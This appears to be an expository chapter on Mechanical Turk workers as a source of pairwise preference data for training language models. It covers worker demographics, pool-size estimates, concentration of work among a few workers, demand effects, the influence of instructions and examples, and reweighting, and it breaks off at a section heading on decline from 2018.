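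For *Demographics of Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis (2010) surveyed 1,000 workers from 66 countries in February 2010. Of these, 46.8% lived in the United States and 34.0% in India, though the abstract gives looser figures of about 50% and 40%. Ipeirotis linked the shift toward Indian workers to Amazon's recent move to pay them in rupees. Previously, workers without an American bank account had received only gift cards. Preference datasets from early 2008 and early 2010 could therefore come from quite different groups of workers, even if the requester used the same settings.

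Ross and colleagues found that about 27% of Indian workers and 14% of Americans sometimes or always needed their MTurk income to make basic ends meet. Workers who need the money have a reason to answer quickly, but also a reason to answer carefully enough to avoid rejections.

*Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018) reports the largest survey, which ran from March 2015 to July 2017. The researchers posted a 30-second questionnaire every 15 minutes. Each posting accepted one worker, who was paid 5 cents and could not answer again for 30 days. They collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 people. By then 75% of workers were American and 16% Indian, and no other country supplied much more than 1%. Women made up 51% of the whole sample and 55% of the Americans. About 60% of workers were born after 1980, compared with 40% of working-age Americans.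 The median household income of the American workers was around $47,000, about $10,000 below the national median.

The survey ran throughout the day and found that the mix of countries changed with the hour. Americans made up about 45% of respondents at 10:00 UTC and about 90% at midnight UTC. If a requester posted a thousand five-cent comparisons and had them back within the hour, the workers' countries therefore depended on the time of posting, unless the requester filtered by location.

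Because the same people could answer repeatedly, Difallah and colleagues could also estimate who was more inclined to participate. Indian workers had 1.46 times the odds of participating, so they estimated the true Indian share at 10% to 14%. Gender, income and household size had no detectable effect. The correction uses data from workers who answered at least once, so it cannot account for people who never took surveys and spent their time labelling images or comparing texts.

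The standard questions also left out circumstances that brought people to the platform. Kauffman started on MTurk in 2015 after an illness that required working from home, and says the work is marketed to single parents, caregivers and people with disabilities. Difallah and colleagues asked about gender, birth year, marital status, household size, income and location, none of which would identify a worker with a disability.

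### More diverse than students, but not representative

Many early users of MTurk were psychologists and political scientists who had previously relied on undergraduates, and the platform looked very good compared with student samples. In *Evaluating Online Labor Markets for Experimental Research*, Berinsky, Huber and Lenz (2012) surveyed 551 American workers in February and March 2010 and concluded that MTurk samples "will always be more diverse than student samples". The workers' average age was 32, compared with 20 in the student samples, and their ages varied much more.

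The claim is sound for age and life experience but weaker for race. In the paper's table, 83.5% of the MTurk sample was white, compared with 42.5% of the students, although the text describes the difference the other way round.

A sample is diverse if it contains many kinds of people, and representative if it contains them in the same proportions as the population of interest. A crowd with members of every age from 18 to 75 is diverse in age even if only one in twenty is over 60. Berinsky and colleagues compared their workers with an internet panel recruited by random telephone dialling, and with the 2008 American National Election Studies (ANES), a face-to-face survey of a national probability sample, to see how far the proportions were off.

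| | MTurk | Internet panel | ANES 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 32.3 | 49.7 | 46.6 |
| Women | 60.1% | 57.6% | 55.0% |
| Black | 4.4% | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| Never married | 50.6% | 14.2% | 26.2% |
| No religion | 41.8% | 13.1% | 26.9% |
| Ideology (7 = strongly conservative) | 3.39 | 4.30 | 4.24 |
| Favour universal health care | 47.8% | 41.7% | 51.0% |
| Favour a drug benefit for the elderly | 63.5% | 74.8% | 80.1% |
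| Favour a path to citizenship for illegal immigrants | 38.1% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

Berinsky and colleagues judged most of these differences to be small, which is reasonable for their purpose. A political scientist who randomly assigns two versions of a message measures the difference between the groups, and an unusual sample distorts that difference only if its members react to the message differently from the public. Someone collecting preferences measures the level of support itself, so if the workers are younger and less religious than the public, their tastes directly affect the scores.

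The workers were clearly more liberal than the ANES respondents, yet they were less likely to support each of the policies in the last three rows of the table, two of them by more than ten points. A researcher who knew that the workers leaned left would therefore have corrected the estimates in the wrong direction. Timing may explain some of the difference, because the ANES interviews took place before the long public argument over the Obama health reforms and the MTurk survey came after it. Age probably explains some of the result on the drug benefit.

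### How many people a study reached

*The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers* (Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues, 2015) found that a typical laboratory was drawing on far fewer workers than Amazon's figure of 500,000 suggested. The study pooled the records of seven laboratories in the United States, Europe and Australia, which had run 114,460 sessions with 33,408 different workers between January 2012 and March 2015.

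They estimated the size of the pool by capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count fish. If the first catch contains *n*₁ fish, the second contains *n*₂, and *m* fish appear in both, then the lake holds roughly

N = n₁n₂ / m

A small overlap means a large population. Difallah and colleagues give an example from their own survey, in which 2,812 workers answered in April 2015, 2,828 answered in June and 593 answered in both months. The formula gives about 13,400 workers.

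Stewart and colleagues used a capture-recapture model that allows for workers joining and leaving, and estimated that the average laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers in any three months. All seven laboratories together could reach about 11,800. Of the workers they observed, 36% had taken part in studies by more than one laboratory. The estimated pool grew with batch size, from about 3,400 workers for the smallest batches to 11,400 for the largest, probably because the keenest workers filled the small batches before anyone else saw them. Higher pay did not enlarge the pool.

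Difallah and colleagues dispute the 7,300. The simple formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to turn up, but very active workers turn up in both catches, which inflates the overlap and makes the population look too small. If *a* is a worker's tendency to participate, the overlap is too large by a factor of

1 + Var(a) / E(a)²

When *a* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula's estimate is only 75% of the population. The spread was far more lopsided on MTurk, where 88% of survey participants had an estimated *a* below 0.1. Stewart and colleagues had noticed the problem and repeated their analysis without the most frequent participants, which raised the combined estimate only from 11,800 to 12,400. Difallah and colleagues reply that this doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining workers still differ greatly from one another. Their own model gives about 178,800 workers,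 and a more cautious method gives a minimum of 97,579.

These totals don't measure the same thing as the 7,300, because the 178,800 includes everyone who was available at some point in 28 months, even people who left before others arrived. Difallah and colleagues estimated that half of the workers left every 404 days. If that rate is right and the population was stable, about 72,000 of the 178,800 would have been present on a typical day. They also calculated that only about 2,450 were active and willing to take the survey at any given moment. Stewart's figure is probably too low even for a single laboratory, but it is closer to the pool a researcher posting small batches would have encountered.

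Stewart and colleagues found that 74% of the pool remained after three months. At that rate, about 30% would remain after a year, whereas the 404-day half-life would leave 53%. Some of the workers who disappeared from the laboratories may have moved to other kinds of task. By either estimate, a study repeated a year later would draw on a substantially different group of workers, so the average preference could change without anyone changing their mind.

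### A few workers can supply most of the data

Even in a large pool, a small share of workers can do much of the work. In *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019) counted 250,810 workers who had completed at least one task through TurkPrime, a company that helped researchers run MTurk studies. The most active 5.7% completed 42.2% of the tasks, averaging about twelve times as many each as the other workers. The 72.4% who had completed fewer than 1,000 tasks did 12.3% of the work. Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues had ties to TurkPrime, which gave them a commercial interest in showing that the pool was large, but their figures are direct counts of recorded activity and, unlike the earlier estimates, do not depend on a model.

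Robinson and colleagues blame requesters for much of the reliance on the same experienced workers. Researchers commonly required a 95% approval rate and at least 100 completed tasks. This kept out untested newcomers, but it also excluded the roughly 35% of workers who had completed fewer than 100 tasks.

These figures mostly describe surveys and experiments, in which each person usually takes part once. In pairwise-choice tasks, a worker can normally keep judging pairs until the batch runs out, so a few workers can supply a much larger share of the data. Roughly 20 workers supplied most of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

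Suppose 100 workers contribute to a dataset, and 20 of them make 80% of the choices. If those 20 choose option A 70% of the time and the other 80 choose it 40% of the time, A wins 64% of the recorded choices (0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40). A model fitted to these choices estimates the preference for A at 64%, whereas counting each worker equally would give 46%.

Concentration also makes the data less informative about people in general than one would expect from the number of answers. A standard measure of the effective number of contributors is 1/Σ*s*², where *s* is each worker's share of the data. In the example it is about 31, although 100 workers contributed. Another 10,000 choices from the same workers in the same proportions would give a more precise estimate of those workers' preferences but would not increase the effective number of contributors.

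### What workers reported about lying, pay and rejection

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, apart from country, which several of the surveys checked against the worker's internet address. Later evidence suggests that Ipeirotis was optimistic in seeing no incentive for anyone to lie in the 2010 survey.

In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed American workers about their experience of the platform. Participants needed a 97% approval rate and at least 100 completed tasks, and were paid $2.50 for about ten minutes. The survey collected 207 responses in a week, and the researchers dropped 59 of them as spam or incomplete. They identified spam by checking the free-text answers for incoherent replies, text copied from the question, and identical answers from supposedly different people.

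Among the rest, 52.0% selected age as a type of question that would cause them to answer untruthfully, 41.5% selected gender and 32.2% selected education. On a separate question, 79.6% said they would answer untruthfully if a question felt like a violation of privacy, and 17.1% if they feared the answer could count against them. Some workers also objected to the options offered, with 38.2% saying they felt that questions about gender did not fully capture their identity and the same share saying this about age.

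The paper's summary, that nearly half of workers reported lying about demographic information, overstates these results. The survey asked what "will cause you to answer untruthfully", not whether or how often workers had done so. Someone who ticked "age" might understate their age by two years on every form, or might once have refused to give a full date of birth to a requester who looked like a scammer. The percentages therefore show that many workers are willing to give false answers, but they don't measure the share of false entries in a dataset.

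There are other reasons for caution. The published percentages fit a base of 152 people, but dropping 59 of 207 responses leaves 148. Also, 70.4% of respondents reported earning more on MTurk than they could elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the median of $1.77 an hour that the paper cites from earlier research. These workers may have been unusually skilled or had no other job open to them. Some careless respondents may also have written a plausible sentence in the text boxes and answered the rest without reading it.

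A claim that a preference dataset has diverse contributors is weak if it depends only on what the contributors reported about themselves. False demographic labels also make real differences between groups look smaller. If two groups are equally large and a share *m* of each gives the other group's label, the recorded gap in their preferences is 1 − 2*m* times the true gap. With 20% false labels, a true gap of 15 percentage points appears as 9, and a researcher might conclude that background hardly matters.

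False demographic claims distort results most for small groups. If 2% of workers are over 65 and 1% of the rest claim to be, a sample of 1,000 will include 20 workers who are over 65 and about 10 who only say they are. About a third of the answers attributed to older people would then come from younger ones. Amazon's paid demographic filters were also vulnerable to false claims, and restricting a task to one group gave other workers a reason to say they belonged to it.

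The workers' views on working conditions bear on the quality of choices more directly. Huang and colleagues found that:

- The lowest pay workers would accept averaged $13.72 an hour, with a median of $12. Bonuses would increase the effort of 73.0% of respondents, but some trusted only requesters with a good reputation to pay them. Very high pay had a drawback, because workers rushed to finish as many tasks as possible before others took them.
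- When a task had a minimum response time, 41.5% filled the extra time with something else. A long response time is therefore poor evidence that a worker read both options.
- Requesters had unfairly rejected the work of 22.4% for finishing too quickly, by the workers' own account.
- The Masters qualification seemed unreasonable to 55.9%. One respondent reported that Amazon had not granted it to anyone since 2019, in which case a requester who demanded it was choosing among people who had joined years earlier.
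- The median worker considered a 98% approval rate a reasonable requirement. The average was lower, at 93.6%.

Workers found subjective ratings and sentiment judgements especially confusing. When asked what would have helped with questions they were unsure how to answer, 69.1% chose an explanation of the question's purpose. Requesters can easily provide one, but in a study of preferences, workers can also infer from it which answer the requester hopes to get.

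### Does background change the choices?

A skewed crowd gives a skewed result only if the over-represented people choose differently. With two groups, the error in the overall win rate is

(share in the sample − share in the population) × (difference between the groups' win rates)

If younger and older people prefer answer A to answer B at the same rate, the workers' age mix doesn't bias the result. Suppose instead that 60% of younger people and 35% of older people prefer A, and that younger people make up 80% of the workers but only 45% of the population. Then 55% of the workers would choose A, even though only about 46% of the population prefers it. This error of almost 9 points is the 35-point difference in the share of younger people multiplied by the 25-point difference in preference between the age groups.

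The 2010 comparison found gaps of this size between MTurk workers and the public on policy questions. A constitutional amendment banning gay marriage had the support of 15.6% of workers, compared with 30.7% of the internet panel. These workers would probably judge two chatbot answers about gay marriage somewhat differently from the panel. The figures give no reason to expect a similar gap for two summaries of a football match, where the choice is more likely to depend on accuracy and length.

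Later datasets recorded raters' backgrounds along with their judgements of AI output, though not from MTurk's pairwise tasks. For PRISM (2024), Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific and had them talk to 21 language models and score the replies. They concluded that it matters who provides the feedback. However, participants wrote their own prompts, so some differences between groups may come from what they chose to discuss. Part of DICES, which Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, avoids that problem because the same 123 American raters judged the safety of the same 350 conversations.

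*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) found that background variables accounted for less than 10% of the variation in people's answers across existing datasets of subjective judgements. Knowing that a rater is a 50-year-old woman is therefore a poor predictor of her choices, and it would be a mistake to treat her answers as representative of women her age.

Demographics may still be important for the average of thousands of choices, even when they are nearly useless for predicting one worker's choice. In the example of younger and older people, age accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the crowd's individual choices, because most of the disagreement is within each age group. Yet correcting the age mix reverses the winner. The effect is largest when the sample is badly skewed and the vote is close.

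### What reweighting can and cannot repair

A researcher who knows each worker's group and the population's proportions can compensate for under-representation by counting answers from under-represented groups more heavily. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the example, younger workers get a weight of 0.45/0.80, or 0.56, and older workers get 0.55/0.20, or 2.75. The weighted share for A is then 0.45 × 60% + 0.55 × 35%, which gives the correct 46%. A developer training a preference model can likewise multiply each choice's contribution to the loss by the weight for that worker's group.

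Weighting makes the estimate less precise because a few answers now determine much of the result. If 1,000 different workers give one answer each, the weights above reduce the effective sample size to about 566. Precision falls quickly as the groups get smaller. Weighting by age, sex, race, education and religion at once divides the workers into hundreds of cells, many with one worker or none, and weighting cannot estimate the opinion of a group with no workers in the sample.

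Reweighting also assumes that the workers in a group choose as the rest of that group would. This is doubtful for people who compared texts for a few cents. A 65-year-old on MTurk was probably more comfortable with computers than most people of that age, and counting that worker's choices three times does not add the preferences of those who never went online. In the 2010 policy answers, support for a path to citizenship was already 11 points below the ANES figure, and weighting the sample to make it as conservative as the country would presumably have lowered it further.

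Weighting corrects the result less well when workers misreport their group. If a quarter of the workers who claim to be older are younger, the recorded preference for A among "older" workers rises from 35% to about 41%. The weighted result is then almost 50%, which looks like a tie even though the population prefers B. Weighting also does not remove careless answers, and it makes those from workers in a rare group distort the result more.

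When some workers answer far more questions than others, the researcher has to decide whether to weight answers or workers. Weighted answers can match the population's age mix exactly even if one 60-year-old made most of the "older" choices. Capping each worker's contribution, or giving every worker the same total weight before adjusting for groups, prevents this but further reduces precision. A reliability model such as Crowd-BT can also counteract the weights, because the minority whose influence it reduces may be the same people the researcher has weighted up.

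Even perfect weights produce a single average. In the example, a model trained on the weighted data would slightly favour B for everyone, including the 60% of younger people who prefer A.

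## Experiments on experimenter bias: does the researcher shape the answers?

Careful workers from a well-balanced crowd can still give misleading preferences if they choose what they think the researcher wants. Psychologists have worried about this since the 1960s. Robert Rosenthal studied experimenter expectancy, in which researchers unintentionally convey the result they expect through their tone, expression or treatment of participants. In 1962 Martin Orne described demand characteristics, the clues from which participants work out a study's purpose. Those who want to be good subjects then behave in the way that would confirm the hypothesis, and the resulting change in their answers is called a demand effect. A page of text can supply these clues, so demand effects can occur without the contact between researcher and participant that Rosenthal's mechanism needs.

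### What changes when nobody meets

Paolacci, Chandler and Ipeirotis (2010), in *Running experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, argued that the platform avoided experimenter bias because workers never dealt with an experimenter and might not know they were in an experiment. They rated the risk of experimenter effects as "none" on MTurk and "low" in a laboratory.

The argument works for tone and facial expression but does not cover demand effects. Yet the article it cites for "experimenter bias" is Orne's, which is about participants picking up clues to what the researcher expects. On MTurk the researcher wrote the title, instructions and examples, selected the pairs, set the pay and decided which answers to reject or discard. Workers also knew that a requester would judge their work, even if they did not know about the experiment.

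Written clues also reach every worker in the same form. If a sentence in the instructions favours longer answers, collecting more votes makes the result more precise without removing the bias. In a laboratory, by contrast, comparing results from assistants with different expectations may reveal such bias.

Published reports often omit the details readers need to judge these effects. *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, a content analysis of experiments in two psychology journals, found that method sections very often did not mention whether an experimenter was present or whether anyone had asked participants what they suspected. Releasing a preference dataset without the instructions given to workers is an equivalent omission.

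### Measuring the effect by exaggerating it

Researchers cannot observe how workers would have chosen with no idea of what the researcher wanted. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, proposed pushing participants in both directions and measuring how far they move. In a simplified version of their model,

choice ≈ natural choice + *r* × *b*

Here *b* is the participant's belief about what the researcher wants, from −1 (a low answer) to +1 (a high one), and *r* is how strongly the participant acts on that belief. One group is told that the researcher expects high answers, and another that the researcher expects low ones. If the message makes *b* positive in the first group and negative in the second, the natural choice lies between the two groups' average answers.

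In a pairwise study, researchers using this method would show two random groups the same pair with opposite hints. If A won 62% of the votes when the hint favoured A and 55% when it favoured B, A would be ahead whatever the workers had guessed about the study. If A's shares were 53% and 47% instead, the order would remain uncertain.

The method fails if the study already contains a clue stronger than the hint. Suppose the instructions show five examples and the longer answer wins in all of them. One added sentence may not convince workers that the researcher wants short answers, so both averages could lie on the same side of the natural choice. The method also fails if too many people deliberately do the opposite of what the researcher wants, but this seems to be rare. The *Online Appendix* compares people's choices with and without a push towards a higher answer. In a task about sharing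 money, 180 of 266 people complied with the push and 7 defied it. In a risky investment task, 146 of 247 complied and 16 defied it.

de Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, roughly 16,000 of them on MTurk, covering eleven standard economic tasks. The weak message told participants that the researchers expected people shown these instructions to do more, or less, than they normally would. The strong message began "You will do us a favor if you". On average, the gap between the groups pushed up and down was 0.13 standard deviations with the weak message and 0.6 with the strong one. The weak message had almost no effect on unpaid effort, but a gap of 0.29 on how much people returned to someone who had trusted them with money. The strong message produced gaps between 0.23 and 1.06.

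None of the tasks was a choice between two texts or images, so the results apply only roughly to pairwise data. When workers split evenly between two options, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points. A gap of 0.13 standard deviations would then be 6.5 points, enough to move the share choosing option A between about 47% and 53%. A gap of 0.6 would move it between 35% and 65%. A mild hint could therefore decide a near-tie but would not overturn a preference of 80% to 20%. An open request could overturn a fairly clear majority.

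### Revealing the hypothesis, with and without a bonus

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether participants who knew the hypothesis would help confirm it. They repeated five published political science experiments in five surveys, three on MTurk and two through the survey company Qualtrics, with more than 12,000 participants in total. MTurk seemed a likely place to find such demand effects, because its workers were experienced and needed requesters' approval. Berinsky and colleagues had warned in 2012 that these workers might be especially inclined to guess a researcher's intent and act on it.

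In one pairwise-choice experiment, participants picked which of two news items they would rather read. Each item had a randomly assigned headline and source (Fox News, MSNBC or USA Today). Some participants received no explanation of the study, some received a hint that it was about news outlets, and others were told the full hypothesis that people prefer outlets friendly to their own party. In a second MTurk survey, some participants were told the opposite, that people would choose outlets critical of their party because they like to be open-minded.

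Telling participants the hypothesis did not make them more likely to confirm it in any of the experiments. In the first news survey it made them slightly less likely to, but this result was borderline and did not recur in the second survey.

Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants a 25-cent bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. On MTurk, the bonus increased the effect under study by 14 percentage points in an experiment about going to war with democracies and by 5 points, a borderline result, in one about welfare. It had no detectable effect on the Qualtrics participants. Mummolo and Peterson tested the bonus on the news choice only on Qualtrics, so they did not test whether payment could sway a pairwise choice on MTurk.

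These results reassure experimenters more than people who collect preferences, because the measure was a difference between differences:

change in effect = (treated − control, when told) − (treated − control, when not told)

Suppose that 40% of the control group and 50% of the treated group support a policy when nobody knows the hypothesis, and that these figures are 48% and 58% when everyone does. The treatment effect is ten points in both cases, but support has risen by eight points in each group. An experimenter estimating the effect can ignore that rise, but it would inflate a measurement of support itself. The news choice experiment is more informative about measuring preferences because the effect it measured, how much people favor a friendly source, was itself a preference.

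### Were the participants paying attention?

A blog post, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), discusses a less reassuring explanation of the null results, that participants may not respond to the hypothesis because they have not taken it in. The original data give this some support. A third of uninformed participants picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. In the first MTurk survey, telling participants the hypothesis outright raised that share by only 14 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in the other. If an extra 19% of participants knew the hypothesis and their answers moved by ten points, the average would move by less than two points, which a survey of this size could easily miss.

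Mummolo and Peterson accept that inattention helps limit demand effects. They also found that the Qualtrics participants, who did not respond to the bonus, were less likely to take in what they were told than the MTurk workers, who did respond. Carelessness and compliance may therefore partly offset each other in a crowd. A requester who filters out workers who skim the instructions keeps those most likely to notice what the instructions imply.

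In another test, participants who correctly guessed the first experiment's hypothesis on their own showed an effect six points larger in the next experiment, with a standard error of four points. Even taken at face value, this difference would raise the average effect only from about 18 to 21 points, because most people guessed wrong.

### Later tests

Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether a dishonest researcher could use the "do us a favor" message to produce a chosen result. Participants made eight decisions about lotteries, delayed payments and donations. The table shows the average shift, in standard deviations, relative to a group that received no message.

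| Participants | Number | Asked for higher answers | Asked for lower answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students | 236 | +0.10 (borderline) | No clear change |
| MTurk | 756 | +0.15 | −0.08 |
| Prolific | 732 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

The MTurk gap of 0.23 is well under half the 0.6 found earlier with the same kind of message. Winichakul and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from changes in the workforce between 2016–17 and late 2020, from the tasks, or from newer quality controls. The students also took part online, listening to recorded instructions, so the comparison does not show the effect of a live experimenter.

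The message never reversed an established effect, even when the researchers asked for low answers in one condition and high answers in the other. But it created a false positive in both online samples, in a task where the true difference was close to zero. Large samples made this more likely because they reduce random error but not bias. In a pairwise study, a bias of three percentage points reaches two standard errors after about 1,100 votes on an evenly split pair. A preference dataset contains many near-ties, and a preference model can learn the same small bias from thousands of them.

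How far participants shift their answers towards the researcher's hypothesis varies between studies. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) tested 2,254 people on Prolific. Telling participants the hypothesis changed what they believed about the study, but had no detectable effect on how they shared money, judged a moral dilemma or felt about a social group. By contrast, *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies and found an average shift of 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis. The predicted range for a new study was −0.46 to 0.89, so participants could shift moderately against the hypothesis or strongly towards it.

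De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that the potential impact of these effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. Each of the three co-wrote one of the main studies supporting that view, so their review is not independent confirmation, but the experiments broadly agree with it. Knowing the hypothesis has little effect on most online participants. Directly asking them for a particular answer has more effect, and paying them for it can have a substantial effect.

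Many experiments show each person only one version of a question, which makes the purpose hard to guess. Pairwise preference work lacks this protection, because a worker who judges 200 pairs can see what varies from pair to pair. If one answer in every pair apologises and the other does not, the worker may conclude that the study is about apologies. De Quidt and colleagues quote an earlier warning that demand effects are probably stronger when the same person sees several conditions.

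### Approval, pay and experience

Of these tests, the bonus experiment is the closest to the ordinary pressures of MTurk, where pay always depended on the requester's approval. Paying for a particular answer and refusing to pay for its opposite create the same incentive. A rejection could also limit a worker's access to later tasks. A worker with 1,000 submissions and a 98% approval rate would fall below the common 95% minimum after 32 further rejections. At five cents per comparison, the worker would lose $1.60 in rewards and access to all the tasks that required 95%.

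None of the experiments above varied the threat of rejection, so its effect on choices is inferred from the bonus results. The effect probably depends on whether workers thought requesters checked for a particular preference. Workers who expected automatic approval had little reason to guess the requester's taste, while those who had been rejected for disagreeing with a "correct" answer to a question of taste had a strong reason. Paolacci and colleagues suggested checking effort with a separate, non-subjective task, so that requesters can penalise carelessness but not opinions.

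Low pay can influence answers without favouring either option. *Are We The Baddies?* (2025) argues that researchers who complain about inattentive and dishonest workers may be getting the data they deserve, and that adequate pay shows participants that their answers matter. On this view, some of the apparent inattention and dishonesty is a response to how researchers treated the workers.

Workers' experience with earlier studies is harder to interpret. A university's pool of students changes every year, but MTurk workers could remain available for years. Paolacci and colleagues warned that a researcher could exclude people who had taken part in the same laboratory's earlier studies but could not identify those who had done a similar study for someone else. When they compared MTurk with other samples, they had to ask participants whether they had seen each task before and drop those who said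 yes. Stewart and colleagues' records showed that such overlap between laboratories was common.

Mummolo and Peterson review earlier research that found smaller experimental effects among experienced participants. This is evidence against experienced workers being better at guessing hypotheses and trying to confirm them, which should make the effects larger. But experience can still bias results, because workers who already know the trick in a classic puzzle no longer give a first reaction, and the experiment then underestimates the true effect.

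In preference tasks, experienced workers could also apply one requester's standards to another's tasks. Someone who has spent months choosing detailed chatbot answers for a company that wanted detail may keep choosing them when a new requester asks only which answer is better. The experiments on demand effects did not test this, but it seems likely enough to justify asking workers about similar jobs.

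### What examples do to workers

Instructions influence workers more than most of the hints in these experiments do, because workers have to read them to do the job. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 crowdsourced datasets for testing language models. Workers had written the test questions after reading a few examples from the datasets' creators. For each dataset, Parmar and colleagues found the most common word pattern in the examples and searched for it in the workers' questions.

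On average, 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the collected questions followed the dominant pattern. In a dataset about how long events last, all the examples and 87.6% of the workers' questions used "how long", although "for how much time" or "what is the duration" would also have worked. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, about 36% of the examples and nearly 60% of the workers' questions asked for a name in a particular way.

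Workers' answers can match the examples without being influenced by them, because some tasks naturally lead to certain questions. But on two of the datasets, the dominant pattern became much less common when workers received no examples, which is better evidence of influence. The pattern also affected models trained on the data. When Parmar and colleagues trained smaller models only on questions with the pattern, the average score was 55.9 on test questions that shared it and 42.2 on the rest.

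Because these workers were writing, examples could influence their work more than they could influence a choice between two finished answers. In a pairwise task, an example can only suggest which features make an answer better. If the preferred answer in every example is also the longer one, a worker may learn to look for length, even if the requester chose the examples for their accuracy. Varying the length, tone and format of the preferred answers would make it harder to learn that rule.

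### Relabelling the same answers in two formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, studied how much the form of the question matters for RLHF data. They took 360 helpfulness items and 360 harmlessness items from Anthropic's data, each with a conversation and two possible answers. After an hour of training, 33 computer science graduate students annotated the items again, with two students judging each item. Each student rated answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same answers in pairs.

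Dsouza and Kovatchev asked about "quality" in their instructions and deliberately did not define it, much as Anthropic had largely left its workers to decide what counted as helpful or harmful. To compare the formats, they converted each pair of ratings into a preference for the higher-rated answer.

| Agreement between two annotators | Preferences from ratings | Direct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference, counting "neither" as an answer | 54% | 59% |
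| Same preference, or at least one said "neither" | 86% | 81% |
| Kappa (agreement corrected for chance) | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Neither format was clearly better. Shah and colleagues had found that choices worked better, but mostly on tasks with right answers, so the advantage may be weakest for the open-ended quality judgements that RLHF uses.

The format did affect individual results. The same student gave the same preference in both formats only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed when choosing directly. The items that caused the sharpest disagreement also differed between formats, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that an item's difficulty depends more on task design than on the item itself, and that the two formats may measure different things.

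The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because no student repeated the same format, and people can change their answers to close choices even when the format stays the same. With only two annotators per item, the list of ambiguous items would also have varied between attempts. A third round that repeated the direct choices would have shown how much of the 40% inconsistency came from the format and how much from students simply changing their minds.

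The instructions were deliberately generic throughout, so the study does not measure the effect of their wording either. Measuring it would require giving randomly chosen groups different instructions for the same pairs in the same format. Including a group that was asked only "which do you prefer?" would show how much each set of instructions changed the votes.

### When an instruction replaces a preference

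Instructions are supposed to change workers' answers. Without them, one worker may judge chatbot answers on accuracy, another on politeness and a third on length, and the votes will mix all three. Telling everyone to judge accuracy removes this source of confusion. If the question is which of two summaries has fewer factual errors, good instructions help a worker who likes short sentences to ignore that preference.

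The reply fails when the instruction settles the question that the votes are supposed to answer. Suppose that 40% of people prefer the more cautious of two answers to a medical question, and the guidelines tell workers to choose the more cautious one. If 90% of workers follow the rule and the rest follow their own preference, the cautious answer wins 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 94% of the votes. A Bradley–Terry fit puts it ahead by about 2.75 in log-odds, whereas free choices would have put it behind by 0.41. The votes show that workers understood and applied the rule, but they don't measure whether people prefer caution.

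Such data can still be useful. A developer may have good reasons to want cautious medical answers, and paying workers to apply the rule is a sensible way to train a model to follow it. But it would be a mistake to describe the result as what people prefer. A high agreement rate makes this mistake more likely, because a clear rule produces consensus among people whose own tastes differ.

Many guidelines dictate some choices and leave others to the worker. Under a rule such as "prefer the more accurate answer, and otherwise the more helpful one", workers must reject an answer with an obvious error, but they use their own judgement when both answers are correct. The dataset then mixes choices that follow the rule with choices that reflect workers' preferences, and the recorded choices do not show which are which. Researchers can separate them if they release the instructions and ask workers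 to mark the pairs that a rule decided. Worker diversity matters mostly for the remaining pairs, because recruiting a diverse crowd to apply a rule does not give them a say in writing it.

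## Comparisons of MTurk with laboratories and other platforms

Studies from MTurk's first decade mostly found that workers read instructions, often more carefully than students did. Findings from 2018 onward were much worse, so the value of a preference dataset depends partly on when workers made the choices.

### Early results

In *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) compared MTurk workers' labels with experts' on five language tasks. When workers rated the emotion in news headlines, it took about four of them on average to match one expert. Another task asked which of two events in a text happened first, a two-option judgement like a pairwise choice, but with a correct answer.

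Psychologists often judged data quality by reliability, usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when each person answers all the questions on a scale in a similar way. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) cites an early finding by Buhrmester, Kwang and Gosling (2011) that alphas for personality scales on MTurk were within 0.01 of those from in-person studies, even when workers earned one cent. Crump, McDonnell and Gureckis (2013) repeated laboratory tasks that depend on precise timing, and their results matched those from traditional samples with few exceptions, according to *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026). Hauser and Schwarz (2016), in *Attentive Turkers*, found that MTurk workers did better on online attention checks than people in university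 participant pools.

High alphas are weaker evidence of data quality than they seem. In *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021) gave people two questionnaires in September 2020. One measured how likely they were to take various risks, and all its questions were worded in the same direction. The other measured how much they enjoyed thinking, and some of its questions were reversed. Among MTurk workers who had failed an attention check, alphas were between 0.79 and 0.88 for the five parts of the risk questionnaire but −0.12 for the thinking questionnaire. Workers who give the same answer to every question look consistent unless the researcher reverses some of them, just as workers who always click left look consistent unless the researcher swaps the sides. The timing tasks and attention checks don't have this weakness, so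 the early evidence on MTurk is still favourable.

### The decline from 2018

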